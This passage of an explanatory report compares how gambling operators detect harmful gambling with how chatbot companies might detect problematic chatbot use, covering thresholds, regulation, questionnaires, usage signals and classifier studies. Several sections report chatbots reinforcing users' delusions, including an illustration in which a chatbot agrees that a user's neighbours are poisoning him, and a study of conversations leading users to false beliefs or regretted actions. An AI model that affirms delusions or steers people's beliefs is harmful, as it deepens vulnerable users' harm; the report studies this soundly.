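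Those last two numbers can be read as a test of a very simple detector, one that flags only an operator's biggest spenders. On the Finnish figures, it would have a sensitivity of 46% and a precision of 29%. That precision is respectable for such a crude rule, but the detector would miss more than half of the people in trouble, and about seven in ten of its flags would be wrong.

Surveys may understate how much heavy gamblers spend. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type*, a Norwegian study, warns that surveys probably miss many of them. Those who do take part may give inaccurate figures. Forrest and McHale cite an Australian study of 514 betting customers in which only 4.1% came within 10% of their true result for the previous 30 days.

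### What one correct flag costs

Suppose an operator correctly flags a customer in the top 1%, who lost £10,300 last year, and phones them. In the Norwegian trial of calls to heavy spenders, losses fell by 30% after a completed call and by 7% without contact. If this customer responds in the same way, they will lose about £7,200 over the next year, compared with £9,600 without the call. The call would therefore cost the operator about £2,400 in revenue and take a few minutes of a trained employee's time. Closing the account would cost it the full £9,600.

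The same call would cost the operator about £63 in revenue from an average customer, and less than £1 from someone in the bottom half of the table. Failing to spot a customer with a problem costs the operator nothing unless the regulator finds out. A false alarm also costs money if the customer cuts back or leaves in annoyance. An operator that cared only about this year's revenue would therefore set a high threshold for acting and prefer a pop-up message to a phone call.

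Over a longer period, the call could bring the operator more money. If the customer would otherwise run out of money after a year and never return, the operator would get £10,300 without the call. With it, a customer who kept losing £7,200 a year would bring in more than that after about 17 months. Vaughan Lewis, a consultant to the industry, similarly told the House of Lords Liaison Committee that companies that used up their customers and replaced them would not last 90 years, as William Hill has. Prochaska said that operators do use up and replace their customers, and that this is why they advertise so much.

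To settle this, someone would need to follow heavy gamblers for several years and record why they leave. At Norway's state operator, more than 93% of the people in the phone trial were still customers a year later, which fits Lewis's account better. But a private company in a competitive market may lose customers faster, and an employee with a quarterly sales target has little reason to think about a customer's finances two years from now.

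### Thresholds that almost nobody reaches

The clearest evidence about industry thresholds comes from *Using “Markers of Harm” to Track Risky Gambling* (McAuliffe, Louderback and colleagues, 2022). A group of gambling companies had committed to using nine behavioural markers to estimate each customer's risk. McAuliffe and colleagues calculated the scores over two years for two groups of online sports bettors, recruited ten years apart. Most never scored high enough to trigger a response. Marionneau and colleagues put the share who ever crossed a risk threshold at less than 1%.

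That figure limits how many cases the system could find. If 4% of the bettors had a gambling problem, as among past-year gamblers in the British survey, a system that flagged 1% of all the bettors could find at most a quarter of the cases, even if every flag were correct. If 2% had a problem, it could find at most half.

McAuliffe and colleagues give three possible explanations. Their samples had characteristics associated with a lower risk of harm, so fewer flags would be appropriate. The thresholds may also have been too high, and some of the markers may have had design flaws. It is unclear from the study how much each contributed. The study also doesn't show that the companies chose high thresholds to protect revenue, since a company with few trained staff might set them high to keep the number of calls manageable.

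Several risk scores did predict later events associated with harm, such as account closure, and McAuliffe and colleagues consider the system's faults correctable. The most active customers were more likely than others to have crossed a threshold. A detector should work this way, but it means that the system disproportionately flags the customers a company would least like to lose.

Marionneau and colleagues describe interviews in which people who had gambling problems said operators had let them keep playing without any intervention, even though their gambling was clearly excessive. Suggested reasons include weak enforcement, poor guidance from regulators and companies' interest in profit. These interviews show that such failures happen, but they don't measure how often.

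### The same software can protect customers or sell to them

An operator's marketing department also wants to know who gambles heavily, which games they like and when their habits change. Companies use the same customer records to personalise games and promotions. Marionneau and colleagues found that one commercial detection product, Bet Buddy, was part of a platform that could use a single algorithm for safer-gambling interventions, promotions and preventing churn, the industry's word for customers not coming back.

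These purposes can conflict over a single customer. A man who has played slots every night for months might lower his deposit limit and stay away for ten days. Both teams could read his record correctly and still respond differently. A harm team would leave him alone because he may be succeeding in cutting down, while a retention team would send him free spins because he is a valuable customer about to leave.

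VIP schemes raised the same problem in a simpler form, since they rewarded the customers who spent the most. Forrest and McHale note that Britain's regulator has introduced rules to deter operators from using VIP status as an incentive for their heaviest customers. Since May 2025, customers in Britain have also had to opt in to direct marketing separately for each product and channel, such as email or text message. This reduces unwanted offers, but someone who struggles to control their gambling may well opt in.

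Shared software can also help. If the system that sends promotions holds each customer's risk score, it can automatically stop sending offers to people at high risk. Lewis told peers that operators invest heavily in looking for markers of harm and that direct marketing has a positive role in preventing it. A regulator could test that claim by checking how many flagged customers received bonuses in the following week. If many did, the operator would evidently be putting sales ahead of preventing harm.

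### Who pays for the research and controls the data

Commercial interests also affect what outsiders can learn about detection. Of the 31 academic studies that Marionneau and colleagues reviewed, 17 (55%) had links to the industry. Five declared direct industry funding, and 12 declared no funding but reported industry connections or affiliations. The other 14 had academic or government funding.

The review's figures for industry funding are inconsistent. Its summary of results puts the number of studies with industry or private-sector funding at 10, or 37%, but 10 out of 31 is 32%. The list of individual studies supports the lower count of five for direct funding, so five is the safer figure to quote.

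Findings from studies with industry links can still be correct. Researchers usually need an operator's cooperation to get account records, and some industry-funded studies, such as Paf's trial of deposit-limit prompts, have produced results inconvenient for their sponsor. Marionneau and colleagues did not test whether studies with industry links report better detectors than other studies. The links matter more because some companies, including the operator Kindred and the software supplier OpenBet, cite these papers as scientific support for their products.

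Operators can also influence research through the conditions they attach to data. Forrest and McHale had one of the largest sets of gambling records ever released to researchers. It included each customer's use of safer-gambling tools and every safer-gambling contact the operator had made, so researchers could in principle use it to find out which of the seven companies waited longest before contacting heavy losers. But the companies required Forrest and McHale to analyse all seven together and barred them from sharing the data with anyone else. The published results therefore describe an average company, and readers cannot use them to compare one company with another.

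Forrest and McHale suggest that companies rarely share data because they worry about revealing their strategies to competitors and about research that makes them look bad. The first concern is legitimate for any business, but a regulator could address both by collecting the data itself. The Dutch regulator already does something like this when it measures how much customers lose before each operator first steps in.

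### The industry's replies

Industry representatives object that critics treat high spending as if it were harm. Lewis told peers that a customer needs to spend only around £100 a month to be in the top 5%, and Waugh puts the threshold for online betting at £83 a month. Both figures are minimums, however. In Forrest and McHale's data, the top 5% by stakes lost an average of about £3,700 in the year, or just over £300 a month.

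Still, the objection has some force. Forrest and McHale cite Australian research in which only 7% to 12% of gamblers who exceeded proposed low-risk limits experienced harm. Some heavy gamblers are rich, and others prefer gambling to more expensive hobbies. Waugh adds that an operator could make its revenue less concentrated by persuading everyone else to gamble more, which would not be an improvement.

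The industry's main argument against stricter rules is that customers will move to illegal sites. Grainne Hurst, chief executive of the Betting and Gaming Council, a trade body, told the Lords committee that these sites have no age checks, deposit limits or self-exclusion and do not look for markers of harm. Hurst said a journalist had registered as "Little Bo Peep, age six" on an illegal site and placed several bets. Lewis said that one site had sent an email that morning advertising its lack of identity checks.

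If a check drives a problem gambler to a site like that, they lose whatever protection the licensed operator offered. Whether stricter detection does more harm than good depends on how many people leave and how many of the rest cut back. Hurst said an evaluation of Gamstop, Britain's national self-exclusion scheme, had found people using illegal sites after excluding themselves. This shows that some determined gamblers switch, but not how many would switch because of a phone call or a financial check.

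The Lords committee was unconvinced that restricting licensed operators' advertising would push customers to the illegal market, according to UK Parliament's *Comprehensive ban on gambling advertising recommended by new Lords report* (2026). Bjoerck (2026) reports in *Industry challenges evidence behind Lords' bid for gambling ad ban* that critics say the committee relied on interviews with state monopolies to dismiss this risk. The government rejected the proposed advertising ban in November, according to Tupikova's *UK Government Rejects Lords Call for a Gambling Ad Ban* (2026).

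Even if the committee is right about advertising, financial checks could have a different effect. Existing customers don't have to do anything when advertising is banned, but they may have to provide bank statements for a check, which gives them a direct reason to gamble elsewhere.

Licensed companies gain from drawing attention to their illegal competitors, as one peer pointed out to Hurst. They also compete with each other. A company that calls customers early may lose them to a licensed rival that calls later, so even a well-meaning operator has a reason to wait. Rules that apply to every licensed company remove that disadvantage.

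### Rules that leave operators less choice

At least 11 European countries have laws or principles that require operators to look out for customers' welfare, according to Marionneau and colleagues. Most leave the details to the operator. Germany, for example, requires an algorithm that identifies potential gambling problems, and Sweden requires operators to monitor customers and contact those who show signs of excessive gambling. An operator can comply with rules like these and still set its threshold for acting so high that hardly any customers reach it.

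The Dutch regulator has gone further by listing specific signals that operators must monitor. They include gambling for more than six hours in a 24-hour period, attempting a transfer without enough money in the bank, and exceeding a monthly limit on net deposits. An inspector can check such a rule by counting. If a customer gambled for seven hours in that period and the operator's system raised no alert, the operator can't use a complicated model to justify the failure.

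This clarity also makes the test cruder. The six-hour signal never flags someone who plays for five hours and fifty minutes every day, but it does flag someone who plays low-stakes poker all day on a single Sunday. Fixed signals work best as a minimum, with a statistical model to find the people they miss.

Some countries limit all customers' payments without first determining who has a problem. Forrest and McHale describe a €1,000 monthly deposit limit for online sports betting in Germany that applies across all licensed operators, so a customer can't avoid it by opening another account. Belgium's limit of €200 a week applies to each website separately, and customers can apply for an exemption.

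Spain plans to replace each operator's own detector with a single test. Evans (2026), in *DGOJ moves to end operator-by-operator gambling risk detection under new consultation*, reports that the regulator reopened a public consultation on the plan in October 2026. Every operator with a national online licence would have to run the test in the first seven days of each month, using the previous 183 days of each player's activity. An earlier consultation in 2025 drew comments about the system's cost and accuracy.

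A common test would stop operators from choosing a convenient threshold, but the proposed schedule is slow, so they would still need a faster check for emergencies. If an operator runs the test on 1 October and a customer starts gambling heavily the next day, the operator might not run it again until 7 November, more than five weeks later. Even then, one disastrous week makes up less than 4% of the 183 days of records, so a test based on averages could easily miss it.

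Britain is introducing financial risk assessments to check whether the highest-spending gamblers are in financial difficulty. These go further than the existing checks on customers who lose £150 in 30 days. In 2023, the government originally proposed assessing anyone who lost £1,000 in a day or £2,000 in 90 days. The Gambling Commission's board decided in July 2026 to introduce the assessments in stages, according to the Commission's *Blog posts*.

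In the Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Letter from the Acting Chief Executive of the Gambling Commission* (2026), the regulator defends the assessments because high-spending customers are two to five times more likely to have debt problems. This is a good reason to look at high spenders first, but it doesn't mean most of them have debt problems. If 2% of all customers had such problems, a fivefold risk would mean that 10% of high spenders had them, and the other 90% would pass the check.

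The decision has met resistance. In *Letter from the Chair to Sarah Gardner, Acting Chief Executive, Gambling Commission* (2026), MPs on the Culture, Media and Sport Committee asked the regulator to publish the full data and methods behind it, which the regulator promised to do in the autumn. The peer Nick Herbert argues in *Minister agrees to meet Peers after renewed concerns about affordability checks* that the checks will drive customers to illegal sites and cost horse racing more than £13 million a year.

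Racing has a stake in this because bookmakers pay it a levy of about 10% of their net revenue from bets on British races. A £13 million fall in the levy would mean bookmakers had lost about £130 million in revenue. Forrest and McHale estimate that the top 1% of horse-race bettors at the seven operators they studied, some 60,000 people, lost about £4,200 each in a year and provided more than half of the companies' revenue from racing. Both racing and the bookmakers therefore depend on people whom the checks are meant to examine.

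British operators received penalties totalling £188 million between 2017 and March 2023, typically for failing to assess customers who were losing large amounts. That is about £30 million a year. Even if all the penalties had concerned online gambling, the yearly average would be only about 0.5% of the £6.4 billion that online customers lost in a single year.

For an individual company, though, a fine can be far larger than the revenue from the customer it missed. Corbett Bookmakers paid about £0.7 million for several faults, including its failure to identify the customer who staked £23,674 in 13 days. At 8.7%, the average betting margin in Forrest and McHale's data, those stakes would have earned the company about £2,100. A fine more than 300 times as large can deter a company even if the regulator catches only a small fraction of such cases, provided the company believes it might be caught.

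Some evidence suggests that tougher enforcement worked. Forrest and McHale report that the number of customers losing more than £500 a month at the largest British operators fell by 8%. One major company said it had cut the share of its income from "high spending customers" from 19% to 5% in three years, although it did not define the term. Revenue at these operators fell by about 16%, which the regulator attributed to a policy of withdrawing from riskier stakes and losses. The operators also expected stricter laws at the time, so fines may not fully explain these changes. Some customers may also have taken their money elsewhere.

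A customer who thinks an operator should have stepped in could try to sue. However, Marionneau and colleagues note that the High Court in England has ruled that gambling companies do not owe their customers a general duty of care, even though the licence conditions might suggest otherwise. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to protect someone, and a company that breaches it can be liable for the person's losses. Operators must still follow their licence conditions, but enforcing them is mainly the regulator's job. If an operator fails to flag a customer, the regulator may therefore fine the company without the customer getting any money back.

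## What counts as problematic chatbot use

Researchers can test a gambling detector by comparing its flags with customers' PGSI scores. Chatbot researchers have no agreed measure of this kind, partly because they disagree about what it should measure. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Many used "dependence", "addiction" and "over-reliance" interchangeably, and eight never defined the problem.

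The literature describes at least four kinds of harm: behavioural addiction, emotional reliance, reinforced delusion and loss of independent judgement. One person can suffer from several of them, but identifying each requires different evidence.

### Behavioural addiction

By this definition, chatbot use is problematic when a person has lost control over it and suffers as a result. Many researchers use the psychologist Mark Griffiths's list of six components of behavioural addiction. Griffiths also co-wrote several of the gambling studies described earlier. The table matches each component with a statement from the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, as printed in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which reports a four-week trial with 981 adults.

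| Component | Meaning | Matching statement |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates the person's thoughts | "I constantly have thoughts related to the chatbot lingering in my mind" |
| Mood modification | The person uses it to change how they feel | "I turn to the chatbot to alleviate feelings of helplessness or anxiety" |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | "I progressively spend more time on the chatbot" |
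| Withdrawal | The person feels bad without it | "I experience anxiety or irritability when unable to access the chatbot" |
| Conflict | It interferes with the rest of life | "I lost interest in previously enjoyable activities due to using the chatbot" |
| Relapse | The person tries to cut down and fails | "I have attempted to reduce my chatbot usage but without success" |

Only some of these signs are harms in themselves. A novelist might think all day about a story they are writing with a chatbot and find the work calming. This counts as salience and mood modification, but the novelist may be well. Conflict means that chatbot use is causing damage, and relapse shows that the person wants to use the chatbot less and can't.

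The World Health Organization's definition of gaming disorder is a stricter model. As Shen and colleagues summarise it, a person must have impaired control over gaming, give it increasing priority over other activities, and continue despite negative consequences, typically for 12 months. A similar definition for chatbots would exclude a novelist who uses one heavily and is content with that use.

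### Harms that do not require addiction

Emotional reliance, which researchers usually call emotional dependence, is harmful when it displaces other people or obligations. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) describes a 50-year-old man with a history of depression who had ChatGPT play five virtual lovers, all based on the same idol. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly characters and avoid the theme of love, and he gradually improved over the next ten days. Many people spend two hours a day on a hobby, so a detector that counted only hours could easily have missed him.

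Distress at losing a chatbot is weaker evidence of harm. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users described grief and anger, which Vasiliu compares to withdrawal. But people also grieve when a close friend moves away, and that grief is not a sign of addiction.

The harm in a reinforced delusion is that a false belief grows stronger, or the person acts on it, partly because of the chatbot's replies. The person may not want to use the chatbot less. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes the direct evidence as mainly case reports and conceptual papers, and cites a case of new psychosis that coincided with immersive chatbot use. Timing alone cannot show that the chatbot use caused the psychosis, since someone in the early stages of psychosis may sleep badly and spend the night chatting. Questionnaires are also a poor way to find people with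 reinforced delusions, because people generally don't recognise their own delusions.

Loss of independent judgement means a person becomes less able or less willing to think without the chatbot. Dagnino and colleagues found converging evidence that heavy reliance erodes skills and that performance falls when the AI is unavailable. They also cite research in which students with AI tools solved more problems correctly but understood the concepts less well. *Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* describes a patient who had come to treat ChatGPT as an authority instead of an assistant. The patient's clinicians used no standardised measure of this reliance, and the case cannot show that ChatGPT caused the patient's loss of confidence.

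This harm is difficult to define because people use chatbots to avoid doing some things themselves. Someone who can no longer do long division without a calculator has lost a skill but may never miss it. It is more serious if a nurse can no longer work out a dose, or if a person cannot send an ordinary email without asking whether it is all right. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* proposes interview questions, such as how patients know when to stop, to distinguish this kind of reassurance-seeking from talking to a chatbot for company.

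### The questionnaires

Vasiliu found at least seven questionnaires on problematic chatbot use. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale has 11 statements, which its designers tested on 1,040 Taiwanese adults. In the version used by Fang and colleagues, people rate each statement from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and their score is the average.

Fang and colleagues measured emotional dependence separately, with five statements adapted from an existing scale of affective dependence. Two of the statements are "When the chatbot distances itself from me I feel an unbearable emptiness" and "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot".

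After the first week of the trial, participants averaged 1.20 for problematic use and 1.45 for emotional dependence. Someone who chose the lowest answer for nine statements and the second-lowest for the other two would score about 1.2 for problematic use. These low scores are unsurprising, since the participants were ordinary adults who had agreed to chat for at least five minutes a day. With scores this low, we can learn little from the average about the few people who might be in trouble.

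None of these questionnaires appears to have been validated against clinical assessment the way the PGSI has. Researchers can compare PGSI scores with clinicians' diagnoses of gambling disorder, but chatbot addiction has no agreed diagnostic criteria. Vasiliu describes the existing tools as in the early stages of validation and says the evidence lacks clinical correlates.

Researchers have mostly checked whether people's answers to related questions on a questionnaire go together. Cronbach's alpha measures this, with a maximum of 1. *Association between perceived usefulness of generative AI for learning and generative AI dependency*, a study of 1,869 Chinese students, reported alphas of 0.79 to 0.82 for the three parts of an 11-item scale. A high alpha doesn't show that high scorers have a problem, because a questionnaire about a harmless interest such as jazz could have one too.

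Dagnino and colleagues also found that some questionnaires measure several things at once. One combined difficulty stopping, seeing ChatGPT as an intimate friend, and preferring it for finding information. Two people could get the same total on it, one because they can't stop and the other because they find ChatGPT more useful than a search engine. Another questionnaire, supposedly based on the diagnostic criteria for addictions, covers the fear of becoming obsolete. A third uses seven items taken from a scale for fast-food addiction.

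### Three patterns in users' own accounts

In their Reddit study, Shen and colleagues started instead from what users said about themselves. They collected posts made between ChatGPT's release and April 2025 in 14 forums, along with up to three of the top comments on each post. Of 794 entries, they kept the 334 in which people reported their own addictive use. Three coders then sorted these by type.

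| Type | Entries | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Escapist roleplay | 125 | Immersion in invented worlds and characters, often in preference to real life |
| Pseudosocial companion | 86 | Attachment to a chatbot as if it were a friend, relative or partner |
| Epistemic rabbit hole | 13 | Compulsive questioning that feels productive but crowds out other tasks |

The other 110 entries had no identified type. The first two types overlap, since a person can fall in love with a character in a story. In those cases the coders chose whichever seemed the main pattern.

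Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described salience, 32% conflict, 23% relapse, 19% withdrawal and 14% mood modification. Shen and colleagues found that people tended to broaden their use by opening more conversations or relying on the chatbot for more kinds of task or support. They did not find tolerance in the usual sense of needing more and more time. If this pattern is typical, a detector based only on rising hours will miss some escalation.

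The type of problematic use may also affect what helps. Among people hooked on role-play, a hobby or another creative outlet was rated helpful in 18 of the 19 entries that included a rating. Spending more time with real people helped in all four companion cases that mentioned it and in none of the three role-play cases. Across all types, trying to stop or cut down was rated helpful in 13 entries and unhelpful in 15. These numbers are far too small to be conclusive, but they suggest that telling everyone to take a break is unlikely to be the best response.

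The sample has other limits. Shen and colleagues found the entries partly by searching for the word "addiction", so they would have missed people who had problems but described them differently. Top comments favour popular opinions, and no clinician examined anyone. The share of each type may also reflect which forums the team searched more than how common that type is among chatbot users in general. The rabbit-hole type is especially uncertain because only nine of its entries mentioned symptoms.

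### The dispute over "addiction"

In *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) argue that researchers are turning ordinary behaviour into a disorder. At least four scales for ChatGPT addiction existed when they wrote, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. They say calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment, and that chatbot research had not provided it. They worry the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools.

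The wording of the scales supports their concern. A programmer who has just started using a chatbot at work could truthfully agree that they spend progressively more time on it, often open it without having planned to, and always need it to be available. The same answers would be alarming if they were about alcohol, but for a work tool they may only show that it is useful.

Later reviews have not found much stronger evidence. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, assessed 22 empirical papers on reliance, attachment and dependence, and rated 16 as lower-grade evidence and six as moderate. Yan selected and judged the papers alone and did not keep complete search records, so another researcher could not fully reproduce the review. But Dagnino and colleagues describe similar weaknesses in the research. Most of the 37 studies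 they reviewed surveyed people only once, so they cannot show whether chatbot use makes people lonely or lonely people use chatbots more. They also object that researchers based many scales on the assumption that chatbot use has the same structure as gambling or gaming addiction, instead of testing whether it does.

Self-reports of addiction also call for some caution. To Vima's *Could it be that we aren't as addicted to social media* reports an experiment with 824 adult Instagram users. When researchers suggested that frequent use might be an addiction, most participants readily accepted the idea, and many were willing to call themselves addicted without any real symptoms. Some of the Reddit users may have adopted the word in the same way.

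Shen and colleagues reply that the reports they studied do describe the consequences and loss of control that sceptics find missing. One person had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and chats but still could not stop. Another felt chest pain when doing anything other than using the chatbot. These reports are harder to dismiss as a loose use of the word "addicted" because they describe specific experiences.

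Golberg (2026) reports in *Accros à ChatGPT ou Claude, ils rejoignent des groupes de parole* that people who cannot quit chatbots are joining self-organised Zoom meetings modelled on Alcoholics Anonymous. This shows that some people find the problem serious enough to seek regular support, but not how many do or whether they have a distinct disorder. Depression or loneliness might explain both the heavy use and the failure to stop.

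Vasiliu takes a middle position, treating problematic use as a possible spectrum tied to wider psychological and social vulnerabilities. This is probably enough for detection, because a student who has stopped sleeping and has failed three times to cut down needs help whether or not psychiatrists eventually recognise chatbot addiction. The sceptics' argument matters more for people who use chatbots heavily with no sign of harm, and a detector should avoid flagging most of them.

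### How common it is

There is no good estimate of how common problematic chatbot use is in the general population. The largest survey that Vasiliu cites followed Chinese adolescents with an average age of 13, and classed 17.1% as dependent on AI at first and 24.2% a semester later. The first round had 5,057 participants and the second had 3,843. In a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, 32.7% showed addictive patterns and 65.8% reported failed attempts to cut down.

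These figures probably overstate how many people would meet a strict definition, because they come from questionnaires without an established clinical threshold and both surveys covered young people, who seem to be at higher risk. The Zimbabwean figures are also odd. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, twice as many students had failed to cut down as showed addictive patterns, even though failure to cut down is one of the main signs of addiction. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* explicitly states that its measure is not a diagnosis, a clinical threshold or a prevalence estimate.

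OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment. That is less than a hundredth of the survey figures, but it covers people of all ages and includes only what the company detected in a single week.

### How the definition changes a detector

A narrower definition lowers the base rate, which lowers precision, the share of flags that are correct. The detector in the earlier gambling example had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 80%. With the same accuracy, about 53% of flags would be correct if 24.2% of users had the problem, as in the second round of the Chinese survey. If only 0.15% did, as under the narrower definition, about 0.5% of flags would be correct, or one in 190. At that base rate, the detector would need a specificity of about 99.9% for even half its flags to be correct.

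The definition also determines which people a detector is trained to find. Four invented users illustrate this. Amy role-plays until three every morning and has deleted the app twice. Bill chats for 40 minutes each evening and has stopped seeing his friends. Carl has spent a week discussing his belief that his neighbours are poisoning him, and the chatbot agrees. Dina asks it to approve every decision she makes at work. A detector trained on an addiction questionnaire would probably find Amy. It could miss Bill, whose use is moderate, and Carl, who has never tried to stop. It might flag Dina, but also colleagues who use the chatbot as much as she does and still make their own decisions.

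*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in managing emotions. Time spent therefore cannot separate these cases. Staff would also be unsure which harm a single score for "problematic use" reflected. A company could instead train a separate detector for each harm, with its own labels and threshold. It could then act on a possible delusion within hours, but wait several weeks before deciding that someone's evening chats had replaced their friends.

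## Signals of harm in chatbot logs

A chatbot company can look for signs of harm in three kinds of record: when and how much someone uses the service, what they write, and what the chatbot replies. Gambling operators rely almost entirely on the first kind.

### Time spent and night use

A company can use message timestamps to calculate how many minutes a day a person spends with the chatbot, how often they return, how much of their use is at night, and whether any of these figures is rising.

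The best-known evidence on time spent with chatbots comes from a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, a joint project of MIT and OpenAI. The 981 people who finished it used ChatGPT with GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of nine groups, which differed in format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and topic (personal, impersonal or whatever they liked). Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely above the required five, but individual averages ranged from 1 minute to nearly 28.

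People who spent more time with ChatGPT were lonelier at the end of the trial and socialised less, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. They also scored higher for emotional dependence and problematic use. The regression coefficients were 0.03 for loneliness, −0.05 for socialising, 0.10 for emotional dependence and 0.04 for problematic use, on scales with four to six points. Each of these associations is unlikely to be due to chance, but time spent is still a poor guide to how an individual is doing. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, the companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), reports a correlation of −0.22 between total time and the change in socialising, which means time accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change.

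The trial also cannot show that the extra minutes caused the harm. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but participants chose how long to chat. Random assignment makes the nine groups similar at the start, but people who chatted for 20 minutes a day may still have differed from people who chatted for five. Participants who socialised less before the trial went on to use ChatGPT slightly more. Adjusting for starting scores accounts for some of these differences, but not for events during the month. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and also chat more, which would add to the correlation even if the chatbot had no effect on them.

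People randomly assigned to the expressive voice chatted for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for those assigned to text. But the two groups also used different chatbots, so any other difference between them could come from the voice instead of the extra two minutes. To test the effect of time alone, researchers would have to randomly assign people to chat for, say, 5 or 30 minutes a day.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), participants on average became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues note that both changes could reflect a general trend, such as the time of year.

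Later trials included such comparisons. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either talked to an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, assigned at random, and used software to block more than 30 services. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, and that group also met more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This is better evidence of cause and effect than the link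 with daily minutes. However, participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, and only 442 of the 625 answered the final survey.

People who had used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from stopping. This is the most useful result for anyone building a detector, because it suggests that long hours were not the main problem. People who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more, perhaps because the chatbot had become part of more of their routines.

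Other studies suggest that persistence and frequency matter more than long sittings. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), young adults who felt dependent on chatbots differed from the others in how often they used them and how their use had changed over time, but not in how long their sessions were. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower well-being, but continued heavy use did, mainly because these people spent less time with others in person. The link between continued use and time with others could run in either direction, since people with less company may keep using a chatbot for that reason.

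Night use has a modest link with depression. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) covers the ChatGPT histories of 766 people who had also filled in a depression questionnaire. Those with at least moderate symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 23:00 and 04:59, compared with 9.7% for the others. Night use overlaps heavily between the two groups. If it follows a roughly bell-shaped curve in each, a detector based on it alone would have an AUC of about 0.60. As in gambling, night use can have harmless causes. The study doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone depressed.

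### What users write

Companies mostly use a second language model as a classifier to search messages for signs of harm. Phang and colleagues built 25 such classifiers. Each gives the model part of a conversation and a question, such as whether the user is seeking emotional support, and the model returns yes, no or unsure. Five broad classifiers detect loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, dependence and problematic use. The other 20 detect specific behaviour, such as expressing affection, and run only if a related broad classifier has returned yes.

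In the trial, the researchers checked each message separately and marked a conversation as positive if any message in it was, which makes false positives more likely in long conversations. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, and its errors are independent. It will wrongly flag about 10% of harmless conversations with 10 messages and 63% of those with 100. A heavy user could then look troubled just because there are more messages to misclassify. For ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the researchers had the model classify each conversation as a whole, so errors on individual messages didn't add up.

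Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers on more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, comparing very heavy users of its voice mode with randomly chosen voice users. Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers, but some people in the top tenth triggered them in more than half of their conversations. Averages across all users would almost completely hide this group. Over three months, emotional content stayed level or declined for most of the heavy users and increased for a small minority.

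The analysis also shows that logs can easily mislead researchers about cause and effect. On the live service, most of the classifiers fired 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text, probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice. When the trial assigned people to voice or text at random, the voice groups did not show more emotional content.

Looking for emotional language can also miss problematic use. Among the heavier users in the trial, impersonal conversations were associated with greater dependence than open-ended ones. For example, someone who asks a chatbot to make every decision at work may never mention their feelings.

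OpenAI used its own classifiers for the weekly estimates mentioned earlier, which it published in October 2025. It also estimated the share of messages that show each sign.

| Sign | Users in a week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

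In Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for a broader kind of harm they call disempowerment, in which a conversation could lead someone to hold false beliefs, make moral judgements that aren't their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values. A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

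The most common severe risk was of false beliefs, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The user seemed severely vulnerable in about one in 300 conversations, for example because of an acute crisis. Moderate or severe risks of any of the three kinds appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

Most of these figures describe a risk of harm. The researchers counted actual harm only if the conversation contained evidence of it, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted for them. In 0.048% of conversations they found signs that users had adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they found signs of regretted or mistaken actions. Both are probably underestimates, since people with a false belief rarely report it as false, and people who regret following advice may not come back to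 say so. The figures also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, which count people over a week rather than conversations.

Anthropic's classifier came within one severity level of human raters more than 95% of the time. This is a weak test on a four-level scale. A program that rated every conversation "mild" would be off by more than one level only on severe conversations, which are very rare.

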